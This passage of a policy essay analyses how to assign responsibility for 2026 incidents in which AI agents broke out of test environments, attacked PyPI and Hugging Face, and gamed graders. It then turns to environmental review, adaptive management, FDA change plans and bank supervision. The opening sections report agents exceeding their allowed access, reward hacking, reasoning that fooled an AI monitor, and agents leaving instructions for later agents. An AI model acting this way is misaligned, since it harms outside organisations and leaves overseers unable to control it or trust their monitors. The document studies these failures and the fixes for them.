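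Lawyers usually begin with the *but-for test*, which asks whether the harm would have happened but for a particular act or failure.

| Contributor | Contribution | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published the package and used the stolen credentials | There would have been no attack |
| Anthropic | Switched off the usual safeguards and set no limits on where the model could look | The safeguards would have blocked the model |
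| Irregular | Supplied an environment with an open connection, after a misunderstanding with Anthropic | The model could not have reached PyPI |
| Security company | Ran the package on a scanner that exposed working credentials | The model could not have entered the database in this way |

A hacking test with those safeguards on would have measured very little, so the answer for Anthropic is less certain than it looks. A more realistic comparison is a test whose prompt set clear limits. When Anthropic later replayed parts of the run and inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped at once 90% of the time. When the reminder came three steps earlier, it stopped only 40% of the time. Mythos 5 might not have followed clear limits set at the start of a run that lasted many hours.

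All four contributors pass the but-for test, at least on the table's assumptions. If each one's share is the harm that would disappear without it, each is responsible for 100%, and the total is 400%. The same kind of double counting occurred with Models A and B. The but-for test can identify causes, but it can't divide harm between them or determine who was at fault. For example, the security company was a cause of its own loss, but its scanner is designed to run suspicious software.

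Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is sensible for preventing further incidents, since any of the four could have stopped the chain of events, but it would not help a court divide the cost between Anthropic and Irregular.

### Hundreds of agents, none of them necessary

The but-for test has the opposite problem in the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had switched off any one of the 700 agents, the others would probably have succeeded anyway, because agents repeated one another's work and sometimes made the same discovery separately. On 9 July, for example, two agents independently gained full control of the machines that contained their tests. By the but-for test, perhaps no individual agent caused the attack, which is absurd. Philosophers and lawyers call this situation *overdetermination*, meaning that the result had more causes than it needed.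 The case of the five asbestos mines has the same structure.

An alternative is to ask whether an act was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. The legal scholar Richard Wright named this the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set", and developed it from work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Suppose the attack needed 100 interchangeable agents and 700 took part. Without any one of them, the other 699 would still have been enough, so no single agent passes the but-for test. But any group of exactly 100 is sufficient only if all its members take part. Each of the 700 agents belongs to such a group, so each counts as a cause under the NESS test.

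Under the NESS test, an agent can be present during an attack without being a cause of it. The LessWrong discussion of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, quotes an agent that called the plan malicious and stayed out of it. That agent is not a cause because it contributed nothing that the attack required.

Like the but-for test, the NESS test does not measure how much each agent contributed. In the example, it treats all 700 agents alike, but the real agents were not interchangeable. METR estimates that a single agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. To apply the test properly, an investigator would also need to know which combinations of agents could have succeeded, which no log records.

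For the Hugging Face attack, an easier solution is to assess the company rather than each agent. The attack would not have happened without OpenAI's test. This solution works only because every agent belonged to one developer. AISI's exercise included models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. If agents from several developers ever carry out an attack that any one developer's agents could have carried out alone, each developer could argue, like the mine owners, that its own agents made no difference.

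A security failure can also have more than one sufficient cause. OpenAI closed one route to the internet and agents soon found another, so neither route was necessary for their escape. This is a good reason to have several independent barriers, as OpenAI now plans, because closing each route only after agents find it would leave the next one open.

### What the investigators examined, and where they differ

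| Investigation | Material covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Agents' activity from April to July, the response, and the training of the main model | A separate review of how OpenAI handles such incidents |
| METR, August | Mostly 7 to 13 July: the message board and about 1,300 transcripts | Earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's systems, OpenAI's response and its planned fixes |
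| Anthropic, July | 141,006 test runs | A set of runs with internet access that the search missed |
| Anthropic, September | A search of about 481 million transcripts, and close study of three incidents | Close study of the January incident; AISI's incident |
| AISI, August | 122 runs of one exercise | Earlier evaluations, which AISI is now auditing |

OpenAI concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, and that one of the training runs behind the main model had made agents more likely to probe systems outside their task. An experiment at Anthropic supports this explanation. None of Anthropic's released models attacked a simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained on tasks that allowed cheating did so in 38% of runs.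 The simulation was much simpler than the real attack, so the result is better evidence of whether a model would attempt such an attack than of whether it could succeed.

OpenAI and METR disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the tasks. METR found that within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as correct answers. The agents expected an automated grader to check how they had obtained the codes, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built such a check, so the agents could have submitted the codes straight away. If METR is right, keeping the solutions off Hugging Face would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

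METR was independent, but its team spent only six days at OpenAI and had to give much of the reading to AI agents that it calls often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR says it noted every important omission. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected its judgment calls in drafting and editing, although it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on LessWrong blames OpenAI for restrictive terms and wants investigators with the access and independence of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. METR has called for fuller investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these would examine training and test whether the planned fixes address the causes, which could take weeks or months.

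In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In September, it withdrew this account and wrote that it should not have inferred what Claude believed only from what Claude said. It now describes two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which means reading evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, which means being willing to risk harm to finish a task.

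The evidence for the change is good. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run in isolation, and they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time. Anthropic then replayed the run from just before the model committed to uploading the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model said that the target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from 11%, yet it went ahead in about 45% with or without the stronger signs. If a mistaken belief fully explained the model's behavior, correcting the belief should have changed what it did. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route.

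In July Anthropic had also taken some comfort from its newest model stopping once it recognised a real target. But the model carried on in most replays of that run, and Anthropic now thinks it may have been luck that the model stopped the first time.

The two accounts are compatible explanations of the harm. Anthropic still believes that nothing would have happened if the environments had been sealed, so the harm required both the open connection and the models' behaviour. Anthropic has changed its view of which one it has to fix.

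### New rules for running the tests

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and within days stopped all work with the internal model behind most of the attack. It is now restricting network access across its research computers and placing high-risk agents behind two separate layers of isolation. Automated monitors check the agents' reasoning and actions, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. On 27 June, though, they had let the run continue. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it reached that conclusion already knowing what to look for.

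Anthropic asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to keeping test environments off the internet by default, checking the isolation before every evaluation, confirming that each task has a solution, and monitoring runs as they happen. It also asked them to instruct the model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that it has no access, because the instruction still applies if the model turns out to have access. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation.

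Monitoring can fail because AI monitors often make the same mistakes as the models they check. Anthropic found this when it ran one of its existing AI monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning about a simulation led it to classify them as harmless. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

Outside reviews are getting longer. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks to investigate all four of its incidents, with access to staff and transcripts from other periods. AISI also plans a review by METR. Having one group examine all three organisations will make the incidents easier to compare, but any blind spot in METR's methods would affect every review.

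Members of Congress have had less success in getting information. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House of Representatives, led a letter to Anthropic on 10 August. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the company's reply insufficient. Anthropic had not released its logs or said whether anyone had seen suspicious network traffic before 23 July, when its review began. Casar pointed out that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months and that Anthropic had started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. He also asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that there had been only three incidents, and a week later the company disclosed the fourth.

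### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems. The second is that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a community or many people. California argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, a comparison the tests' designers had left out of scope. Neither claim requires harm as large as the catastrophic risks SB 53 covers.

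Much may depend on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's own timeline gives this some support, since staff had seen agents reach the internet in May and take over a server by early July. In OpenAI's favour, it had rebuilt the server and blocked the known routes before it resumed testing, and it says that the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand how significant the message board was. But the company knew that its agents had got past one barrier, and it restarted the test two days after discovering this.

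The complaint also says that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents were cyberattacks.

California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. The total depends on what counts as one violation. Counting 80 incidents would cost a defendant $200,000, while counting each of the 17,613 actions recorded at Hugging Face would cost about $44 million. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

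OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He listed the published reports and stronger safeguards among the company's responses in a fuller statement for the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other developers had similar incidents, so a court order against OpenAI alone would leave the same kind of test running elsewhere, though those incidents do not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

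## Environmental review, cumulative effects and adaptive management

American judges have been deciding for half a century which harms a reviewer may leave out. Many of the disputes concern the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a 1970 law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major decision, such as licensing a railway, before making it. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), NEPA does not mandate particular results. An agency can approve a damaging project as long as it has properly studied the damage.

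### What an impact statement covers

An agency that expects significant effects must write an *environmental impact statement*. If it expects none, or doesn't know, it can start with a shorter assessment. Decisions in a category that normally has no significant effect usually need neither. The full statement describes the reasonably foreseeable effects, the unavoidable harm, and the alternatives. One alternative is always to take no action, which is NEPA's equivalent of the world without the product.

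In 1978 the council, a White House office that advises agencies on NEPA, issued regulations that divided effects into three kinds.

| Kind of effect | Definition | Example for a new railway |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The project causes it at the same time and place | Crews clear habitat to lay the track |
| Indirect | The project causes it later or farther away, but it is reasonably foreseeable | Soil washes off the embankment and harms fish downstream |
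| Cumulative | The project's effect added to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever takes them | Exhaust from the trains adds to fumes from existing oil wells |

Cumulative effects matter most when harm occurs only above a threshold. Suppose that the fish in a stream can survive 100 units of a pollutant a day. Farms already release 70, and a proposed factory and a proposed mine would each release 20. Either project alone would bring the total to 90, which the fish would survive, but both together would bring it to 110 and kill them. A review of the factory would miss this hazard if it counted the farms' pollution but not the mine's. NEPA requires the agency to describe the harm, but not to decide whether the factory or the mine would be responsible for it.

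### The railway, the wells and the refineries

The leading case on how far an environmental review must reach arose from a proposed 88-mile railway in Utah. The line would have linked the Uinta Basin, where companies extract a waxy crude oil, to the national rail network, and through it to refineries on the Gulf Coast. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, completed its environmental impact statement in August 2021 and approved the line some months later (Kranz and Perls, 2025, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*). Eagle County in Colorado and several environmental groups sued.

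A federal appeals court ruled for the challengers in 2023. It held that the Board should have analysed the effects of the extra drilling and refining, because the railway's undisputed purpose was to increase oil production and the Board could refuse a line whose environmental harm outweighed its transport benefits.

On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The vote was 8–0, with one justice not taking part, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion starts from NEPA's text, which covers the effects of the "proposed action", in this case a railway. The wells and refineries were separate projects, and a separate project breaks the chain of *proximate causation* (a link close enough for the law to hold someone responsible), even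 if it is foreseeable. The Board also had no power to regulate drilling or refining, which other agencies would review.

The majority also ruled this way because it thought judges had turned a modest procedural law into a means of delaying construction. It told them to give agencies "substantial deference" on how broad and detailed a review should be.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for three justices, agreed with the result for a narrower reason. She concluded that the Board could not lawfully reject a railway because of harm done by its freight, so a study of that harm could not have affected the Board's decision. The appeals court had believed that the Board could reject a railway on that ground. Much of the case depends on this disagreement, because information about the oil is useful mainly to an agency that can reject the railway because of it.

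Under the ruling, an agency may still have to study distant effects that the project itself causes, such as run-off that harms fish many miles away or emissions that drift downwind. It may also have to treat closely related projects as one, and it can study more than the law requires.

### Harms that no project owns

*A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025), on the UC Berkeley and UCLA law faculty blog Legal Planet, objects to the majority's account of causation. It points out that in ordinary injury law, a foreseeable act by someone else often does not break the chain of causation. A landlord who refuses to repair a tenant's lock, for example, may be liable for a later burglary. NEPA requires an agency only to study a harm, not to pay for it, so there is less reason to use a strict test of causation than in a suit for damages.

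Kavanaugh answered that a modest infrastructure project should not become a "scapegoat" for everything from drilling to refinery emissions. That is a fair concern about blame, but a weaker reason not to record the harm.

Kranz and Perls object to the assumption that somebody else will review what the Board leaves out. Most federal environmental laws regulate one source or one pollutant at a time, and Congress and the agencies are exempting more projects from review. In June 2025, days after the ruling, the Interior Department approved the expansion of the Bull Mountains coal mine in Montana. The coal was to go to Japan and South Korea, where no American agency will license the furnaces that burn it. The department wrote that it had no control over the burning of the coal and so did not have to analyse it.

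The Utah wells support the Court's reasoning better, because other bodies must approve them. But if the Board may treat the wells as separate from the railway, the bodies that approve the wells may also treat the railway and one another's wells as separate. Each review could then be lawful even though nobody studied the combined effects. The same gap would arise if the developers of models A and B each left the other's model out of their tests.

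*After Cumulative Effects* (Paterson, 2026) applies the ruling to Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline for oil from Canada's tar sands. The government's 2014 review estimated that this oil produces about 17% more greenhouse gas per barrel over its life cycle than average American crude. Under the ruling, that estimate would have been optional, although these emissions were the pipeline's most contested effect.

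Opponents also fear *segmentation*, in which an agency splits one project into parts that each look harmless. A forest-thinning plan in Washington State shows that this can happen without bad intent. The Forest Service first proposed to treat about 77,000 acres. After a wildfire, it cut the project by 69% and made the rest a second project, called Midnight. Its final assessment of the smaller project did not address the combined effects of the two. Writing for a federal appeals court in *North Cascades Conservation Council v. United States Forest Service*, Judge Gould (2025) held that this omission violated NEPA, because the agency had already studied the Midnight area in its draft and an official had called the second project likely.

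That decision came 27 days before *Seven County*, but a similar ruling would probably still stand. *One Year After Seven County* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's review of 44 later decisions, found that agencies won more than 80% of them but remain vulnerable if they skip cumulative effects or ignore an obviously adjacent project. The Forest Service controlled both halves of its forest plan, so it could not have argued that Midnight was outside its authority.

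### The rules on cumulative effects since 2020

The duty to study cumulative effects has depended heavily on regulations, which a new administration can replace. Since 2020 the government has repealed the duty, restored it and repealed it again.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | The council drops its separate definition of cumulative effects |
| April 2022 | The council restores it |
| May 2024 | The council keeps it in a wider revision |
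| February 2025 | The council issues a rule removing all its NEPA regulations from April |
| January 2026 | The council makes the removal final |
| February 2026 | The Interior Department stops requiring analysis of direct, indirect and cumulative effects |

The council acted in 2025 because President Trump had revoked the 1977 order directing it to write regulations, and it concluded that without the order it might have no authority to bind other agencies. It now notes in its guidance that the statute does not contain the term "cumulative effects". The Interior Department went further than the guidance and rescinded more than 80% of its own NEPA regulations, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*.

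None of these changes prohibits agencies from studying cumulative effects, and the statute still requires them to consider reasonably foreseeable ones. Many pending lawsuits also concern decisions agencies made under the old rules. WilmerHale expects challenges over cumulative effects to get harder as courts begin to apply the new procedures.

### Adaptive management

Even a broad environmental review is a forecast that an agency normally makes only once. In the 1970s the ecologist C. S. Holling and several colleagues argued that a single forecast is poorly suited to ecosystems, which change constantly and often surprise their managers. Their 1978 book, *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*, proposed that managers keep measuring the results of a decision and revise it as they learn. Carl Walters developed the experimental side of this approach in *Adaptive Management of Renewable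 Resources* (1986), in which managers choose some actions partly to learn how the ecosystem responds.

Ruhl and Fischman (2010), in *Adaptive Management in the Courts*, describe the method as a repeating cycle. In a hypothetical river where a native fish is declining, it might go like this:

1. **Objective.** The managers set a measurable goal of 5,000 adult fish.
2. **Competing models.** One model blames warm water for the decline, and another blames predators. Each predicts a different result if the water gets colder.
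3. **Action and monitoring.** The managers cool the water and count both the fish and their predators.
4. **Trigger.** They have agreed in advance that if the count falls below 4,000, they will start removing predators within a month.
5. **Revision.** They give more weight to whichever model predicted better, change the plan and begin again.

Adaptive management differs from trial and error in its second step, in which managers write down rival predictions before they act. They can then learn from an action that fails, whereas with trial and error they may not know why an action worked. The US Fish and Wildlife Service recognises a passive version, in which managers use what they know to choose one best action, and an active version, in which they test several.

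Adaptive management has limits, some of which the Interior Department listed in a 2007 order. Managers need clear objectives, uncertainty they can express as testable models, and a real opportunity to apply what they learn.

### Glen Canyon Dam's cold water

Glen Canyon Dam holds back the Colorado River in northern Arizona to form Lake Powell. Under a 1992 law meant to protect the Grand Canyon downstream, the government set up an adaptive management programme at the dam in 1997. *Using large-scale flow experiments to rehabilitate Colorado River ecosystem function* (2016) describes the programme and its 25-member advisory committee. One of the programme's concerns is the humpback chub, a threatened native fish.

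As drought lowered the lake, its warm surface water sank towards the intakes of the dam's turbines, and the river below the dam grew warmer. Smallmouth bass, which eat young chub, began breeding there in 2022. The objective for the river's flow in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Nonnative Fish Strategic Plan* (2026) is to stop the bass from spawning successfully.

The bureau, which runs the dam, could cool the river by releasing deeper water through bypass pipes. According to a conference abstract from the Society for Freshwater Science (2026), scientists predicted that colder water would slow the breeding and growth of bass and help rainbow trout to grow. They also predicted that it would slow the growth of the chub, which the treatment was meant to save, because chub prefer warmer water.

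The trigger was an average river temperature above 60°F (about 15.5°C) for three consecutive days at a fixed point downstream, according to the Bureau of Reclamation. The bureau released cold water from July to November 2024. In 2025 the releases were shorter and aimed to cool a different stretch (Bureau of Reclamation minutes, 2025).

The results were good. The bureau suspects that no young bass hatched in either year, and the scientists found that bass catches and the growth of all the fish matched their forecasts under several sets of assumptions. This supports the treatment but does little to show which set is right. By February 2026 the chub were numerous, but the trout were still doing badly.

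It is less certain how much of this was due to the cold water, because biologists were also catching and removing bass, and in 2025 a contractor dug a channel through a backwater where the bass had been spawning. Nobody could observe what would have happened in the Colorado River without the cold water.

In summer 2026 the river's temperature passed the trigger again. KJZZ's *Protections for Grand Canyon native fish in limbo* (2026) reports that the water at Lees Ferry, near the dam, had stayed at or above 15.8°C since 2 July. This time the bureau did nothing for a month and then cancelled the releases. Lake Powell was less than a quarter full, and water sent through the bypass pipes generates no electricity. The Arizona Daily Star reports that the programme had already cost more than $20 million in replacement power and could have cost up to $40 million in 2026.

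In February, Wayne Pullan, the bureau's regional director, told a committee that the bureau could not just take a year off and see what happened, "because we haven't studied that". In August he announced that the bureau would take a year off and rely on catching more bass instead.

The decision may have been reasonable, since the bureau also has to keep the dam's power plant running. But reaching the trigger only meant that officials would consider acting. Nobody had committed the bureau to releasing the water or set the conditions under which it could refuse. The drought that warmed the river also made cold water more expensive, so the response was most likely to fail when the fish most needed it. A company whose safeguards cost more as its models improve would have a similar problem.

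### When a promise to adapt replaces a decision

Ruhl and Fischman think most agencies practise a diluted version of adaptive management, which they call "a/m-lite". An agency approves a project, promises to monitor it and puts off the remaining decisions. For instance, a 2008 federal rule on replacing destroyed wetlands requires developers to write an adaptive management plan, but leaves a local engineer to work out the "appropriate measures" once something goes wrong.

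Choosing the response later is convenient for an agency that does not want to settle a difficult question before it approves a project. The public can't comment on a response that nobody has chosen, and a court can't enforce it. Ruhl and Fischman found that judges liked adaptive management in theory but were often disappointed by what agencies did with it. Above all, judges did not accept a promise to adapt as a substitute for showing that a plan would meet the law's requirements.

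According to a review of the case law by the Environmental Defense Fund (2018), courts tend to uphold a plan if it specifies how the agency will monitor, what thresholds will make it consider acting, and which measures it will then use. A U.S. Forest Service report on triggers adds that the monitoring and measures should be enforceable and have deadlines. By these standards, Glen Canyon had good monitoring, an exact threshold and a specific measure, but no commitment to use it.

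Courts have recently applied similar reasoning to *condition-based management*, in which the Forest Service approves a list of treatments and decides later where to use each one. In the Washington case, Gould allowed this but called it "a close case". The plan covered at most 21,149 acres, and the agency had mapped each unit and worked out the effects of using every treatment everywhere it could. A court in Alaska had earlier rejected a plan for 1.8 million acres that did not specify where the logging would happen.

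Since *Seven County*, judges have let agencies limit the scope of a project's review, but they still expect specific analysis within that scope. The Spokesman-Review's *Judge sides with environmentalists on timber project in Pend Oreille County* reports that in September 2025 a judge ruled against another Washington project because its logging maps were "too vague to ensure a hard look". In December a Montana court cancelled the approval of a condition-based project near Yellowstone because the agency had put off analysis that it needed to do first, according to the National Law Review's *Montana Decision Reaffirms That Federal Environmental Laws Require Specific, Record Based Analyses* (2026).

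Even when a trigger is precisely defined, managers still have to decide where to set it, and *Decision-making triggers, adaptive management, and natural resources law and planning* identifies this as the hardest question. If managers wait for clear evidence of decline, it may be too late to reverse it, but if they act on the first bad reading, they will spend a lot of money on false alarms.

### Change plans for AI medical devices

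The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same question with medical software that uses AI. A manufacturer may want to retrain its software every few months, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

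The FDA's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts. The example in the table is hypothetical.

| Part | What it must contain | Example: software that flags strokes on brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Retrain the software to read scans from two more brands of scanner |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks set in advance | Release the new version only if it is very likely to catch at least 87% of strokes |
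| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together | Check that adding both brands does not make the software worse on the original one |

The pass mark has to specify how the new version will be tested. Suppose "very likely" means the whole 95% confidence interval must be above 87%. If the new version catches 364 of 400 strokes, or 91%, the interval starts at about 88% and the version passes. It would fail with the same rate on 100 strokes, because the interval would start at about 84%. A manufacturer that could choose the number of scans afterwards, or keep testing until it got a good result, would have much more freedom than the plan appears to allow.

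Such a plan meets most of the standard that courts have applied to environmental agencies. It has a measurable threshold and a committed response, since a version that fails must stay off the market. The manufacturer may have to apply again for a change that the plan does not cover. The plan is also enforceable, unlike the trigger at Glen Canyon.

It also handles cumulative change well. The impact assessment covers the combined effect of all the planned changes, and each comparison is with the device before any of them. By law, manufacturers seeking clearance for a new device must use the version the FDA originally reviewed as the reference, not one updated under a plan. This guards against drift, such as five successive increases of 10% compounding to an increase of 61%.

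The plans are weaker on monitoring. Their main purpose is to let a manufacturer make improvements, so changes usually begin when the manufacturer wants to update the software. If a hospital's patients change and the existing software starts missing strokes, a plan written for new scanners may not cover the problem. The FDA can require a manufacturer to report that a device is not working as intended under its plan. To fully meet the courts' standard, a plan would also have to set the error rate at which the manufacturer must withdraw the software or return to an older version, and how quickly it must do so.

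### Where the comparison with general-purpose models fails

A medical device's intended use makes the rest of the plan possible. Stroke software has one main job, so a manufacturer can collect scans with known answers and set a pass mark. People use a general-purpose model for tasks as different as writing contracts, finding software flaws and talking about their marriages. Retraining that makes it better at programming may also make it better at hacking, and no single test set would show both. A developer could still write a plan for one capability at a time, such as help with growing pathogens, but it would have to know which capabilities to list.

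As with models A and B, a competitor's release can make an older model more dangerous without any update, and a plan triggered by the developer's own changes would not cover this case. The plan would need triggers for outside events, such as the release of a powerful open-weight model or the first known attack that combined two companies' products. Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports and the monitoring duties in the European Code of Practice could supply some of the information, but having it would not commit anyone to respond.

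AI risks are also harder to monitor than a bass population, because monitoring can change the behaviour being measured. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and a criminal may change tactics after reading a published threshold.

The most serious difference is that people may not be able to survive or correct some mistakes with AI, as adaptive management requires. If skipping the cold-water releases in 2026 lets the bass multiply, the bureau can resume them the next summer, though it may have more bass to deal with. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied. For a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic, a trigger would have to rest on early signs, such as laboratory results or near misses, because acting after the harm would be too late. Nobody yet knows how reliably those signs predict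 the catastrophe.

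## Bank supervision and the sharing out of joint risk

Environmental law can require an agency to describe the combined harm from several projects, but not to decide how much of it to attribute to each one. Since the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors have tried both to describe the combined risk from banks and to attribute a share of it to each bank.

In 1995 the Bank of England let the merchant bank Barings fail because it expected no serious effect on other banks, and it was right. In September 2008 the US authorities rescued AIG, an insurance company, because they feared its collapse would damage the wider economy. *The systemic importance of financial institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2009) contrasts these decisions to show that the effect of a firm's failure on others can matter more than the failure itself. *Microprudential* supervision examines each firm separately,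 while *macroprudential* supervision examines the financial system as a whole.

### Two sound banks that fail together

Suppose two banks each have £100 million of assets, half of them in the same kind of corporate bond, and £92 million of debts. The remaining £8 million is each bank's *capital*, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. A supervisor tests each bank by assuming that its depositors panic and it has to sell bonds in a hurry. Buyers are scarce, so the price falls by 10% if one bank sells and by 20% if both do.

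| Who sells | Fall in bond price | Loss to each bank | Capital left in each bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bank | 10% | £5 million | £3 million |
| Both banks | 20% | £10 million | −£2 million |

Each bank passes its own test with £3 million to spare. But if the same rumour frightens both banks' depositors, both banks sell bonds in a hurry, each sale costs the other bank £5 million, and both fail. Economists call this hurried selling a *fire sale*. It creates an externality, because neither bank has a reason to consider the other's loss when it decides how many bonds to buy.

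The supervisor could have found the problem by testing each bank against a 20% fall. But to choose that figure, it would have needed to know that the other bank held the same bonds and would sell them at the same time, and it could not learn this from the bank it was testing.

The two banks in the example owe each other nothing, but losses can also pass along a chain of loans, when one bank cannot repay a second, which then cannot repay a third. In *CoVaR*, Adrian and Brunnermeier consider such direct links less important in practice than indirect effects like falling prices. They also note that many small banks with similar holdings can be "systemic as a herd". The failure of one would harm hardly anyone, but whatever causes it is likely to bring down the rest. Hoarding cash in a panic is prudent for a single bank, but it adds to the danger if every bank does it, because then nobody can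 borrow.

### The Bank of England's two-round exercise

In an ordinary stress test, a supervisor gives banks a bad scenario and checks whether each would survive it. The Bank of England wanted to know how firms' reactions would combine, so it designed a "system-wide exploratory scenario" that was explicitly not a test of any participant. In its final report, the Bank calls it the first exercise of its kind in the world (Bank of England, 2024). About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and asset managers.

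The scenario lasted ten business days. A geopolitical shock pushed up yields on UK government bonds by 1.15 percentage points and the extra yield on sterling corporate bonds by 1.3 points, and a hedge fund defaulted. The exercise then had three main steps:

1. Participants estimated their losses and reported what they would sell, borrow or refuse to lend.
2. The Bank added up the answers, scaled them to the whole market, and compared what each group of firms expected from the others with what those others said they would do.
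3. The Bank made the scenario worse to reflect the combined reactions and asked participants how their plans would change.

The third step is what an ordinary stress test lacks, because it makes the firms' own reactions part of the conditions they face.

Pension funds, insurers and other non-banks faced about £94 billion of *margin calls*, which are demands for more collateral when a position loses value. Many expected to raise cash in the repo market, where firms borrow for short periods against bonds. But the banks said they would generally not lend more at the start of the shock and might not renew some existing loans. Each firm's plan looked reasonable by itself, so a review of one firm would probably have missed the conflict.

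The exercise also found that the market for sterling corporate bonds could suddenly seize up, because firms wanted to sell much faster than anyone was willing to buy. The government bond market coped, partly because funds used by pension schemes had built up larger reserves since a crisis in 2022. The Bank warns that regulation does not require some of the extra resilience it found across the system, so that resilience could weaken as memories of past crises fade.

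These results depend on what firms said they would do and on what they held on 31 October 2023. Hedge funds were net lenders in the market for loans against government bonds on that date, but they became large borrowers during 2024, so the same shock could have had a different effect a year later. The exercise, which covered two weeks of imagined events, was also slow. The Bank launched it in June 2023 and reported 17 months later, by which time an AI developer might have replaced its leading model more than once. The Bank still found the method useful enough to repeat, and its *System-wide exploratory scenario* page describes a second exercise, on private markets, launched in December 2025.

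### Surcharges for the largest banks

The exercise revealed shared weaknesses but did not assign any firm a share of them. Supervisors come closer to assigning shares when they make the most important banks hold extra capital. The Financial Stability Board, set up by the G20 countries in 2009, publishes a list of banks whose failure could disrupt the world economy. The 2026 list has 29 banks (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*).

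The list has five categories, with surcharges from 1% to 3.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets (a total in which riskier assets count for more). JPMorgan Chase has the highest surcharge of any bank, 2.5%. Supervisors try to keep the 3.5% category empty to deter banks from growing into it, according to Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026). BNP Paribas moved from 1.5% to 2% this year. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, that increase would require another $5 billion of capital.

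Supervisors use a score to place banks in categories. OKdiario's *Banco Santander gana más peso en la banca mundial* (2026) lists the score's five components: the bank's size, links with other banks, complexity, international presence, and how hard its services would be to replace. None of these estimates damage, and a bank with twice the score would not necessarily do twice the harm. The surcharge makes a bank's failure less likely and gives the bank a reason to stay small and simple, but it is not set to match the expected cost to everyone else.

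Even a simple score needs updating. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve, which sets the surcharges for American banks, proposed changing its formula to reflect changes in the economy and adjusting it every year. Campbell, Flowers and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, argue that the proposal does not go far enough, because fixed parameters have raised surcharges as the economy grew, even when banks became no more important. They write for a trade group of the largest American banks, which would save money if the Federal Reserve agreed. But any fixed number can become a poor measure of what it was meant to capture. California's computing threshold had the opposite fault, covering too little because it missed efficient AI models.

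### Measuring a bank's part in a crisis

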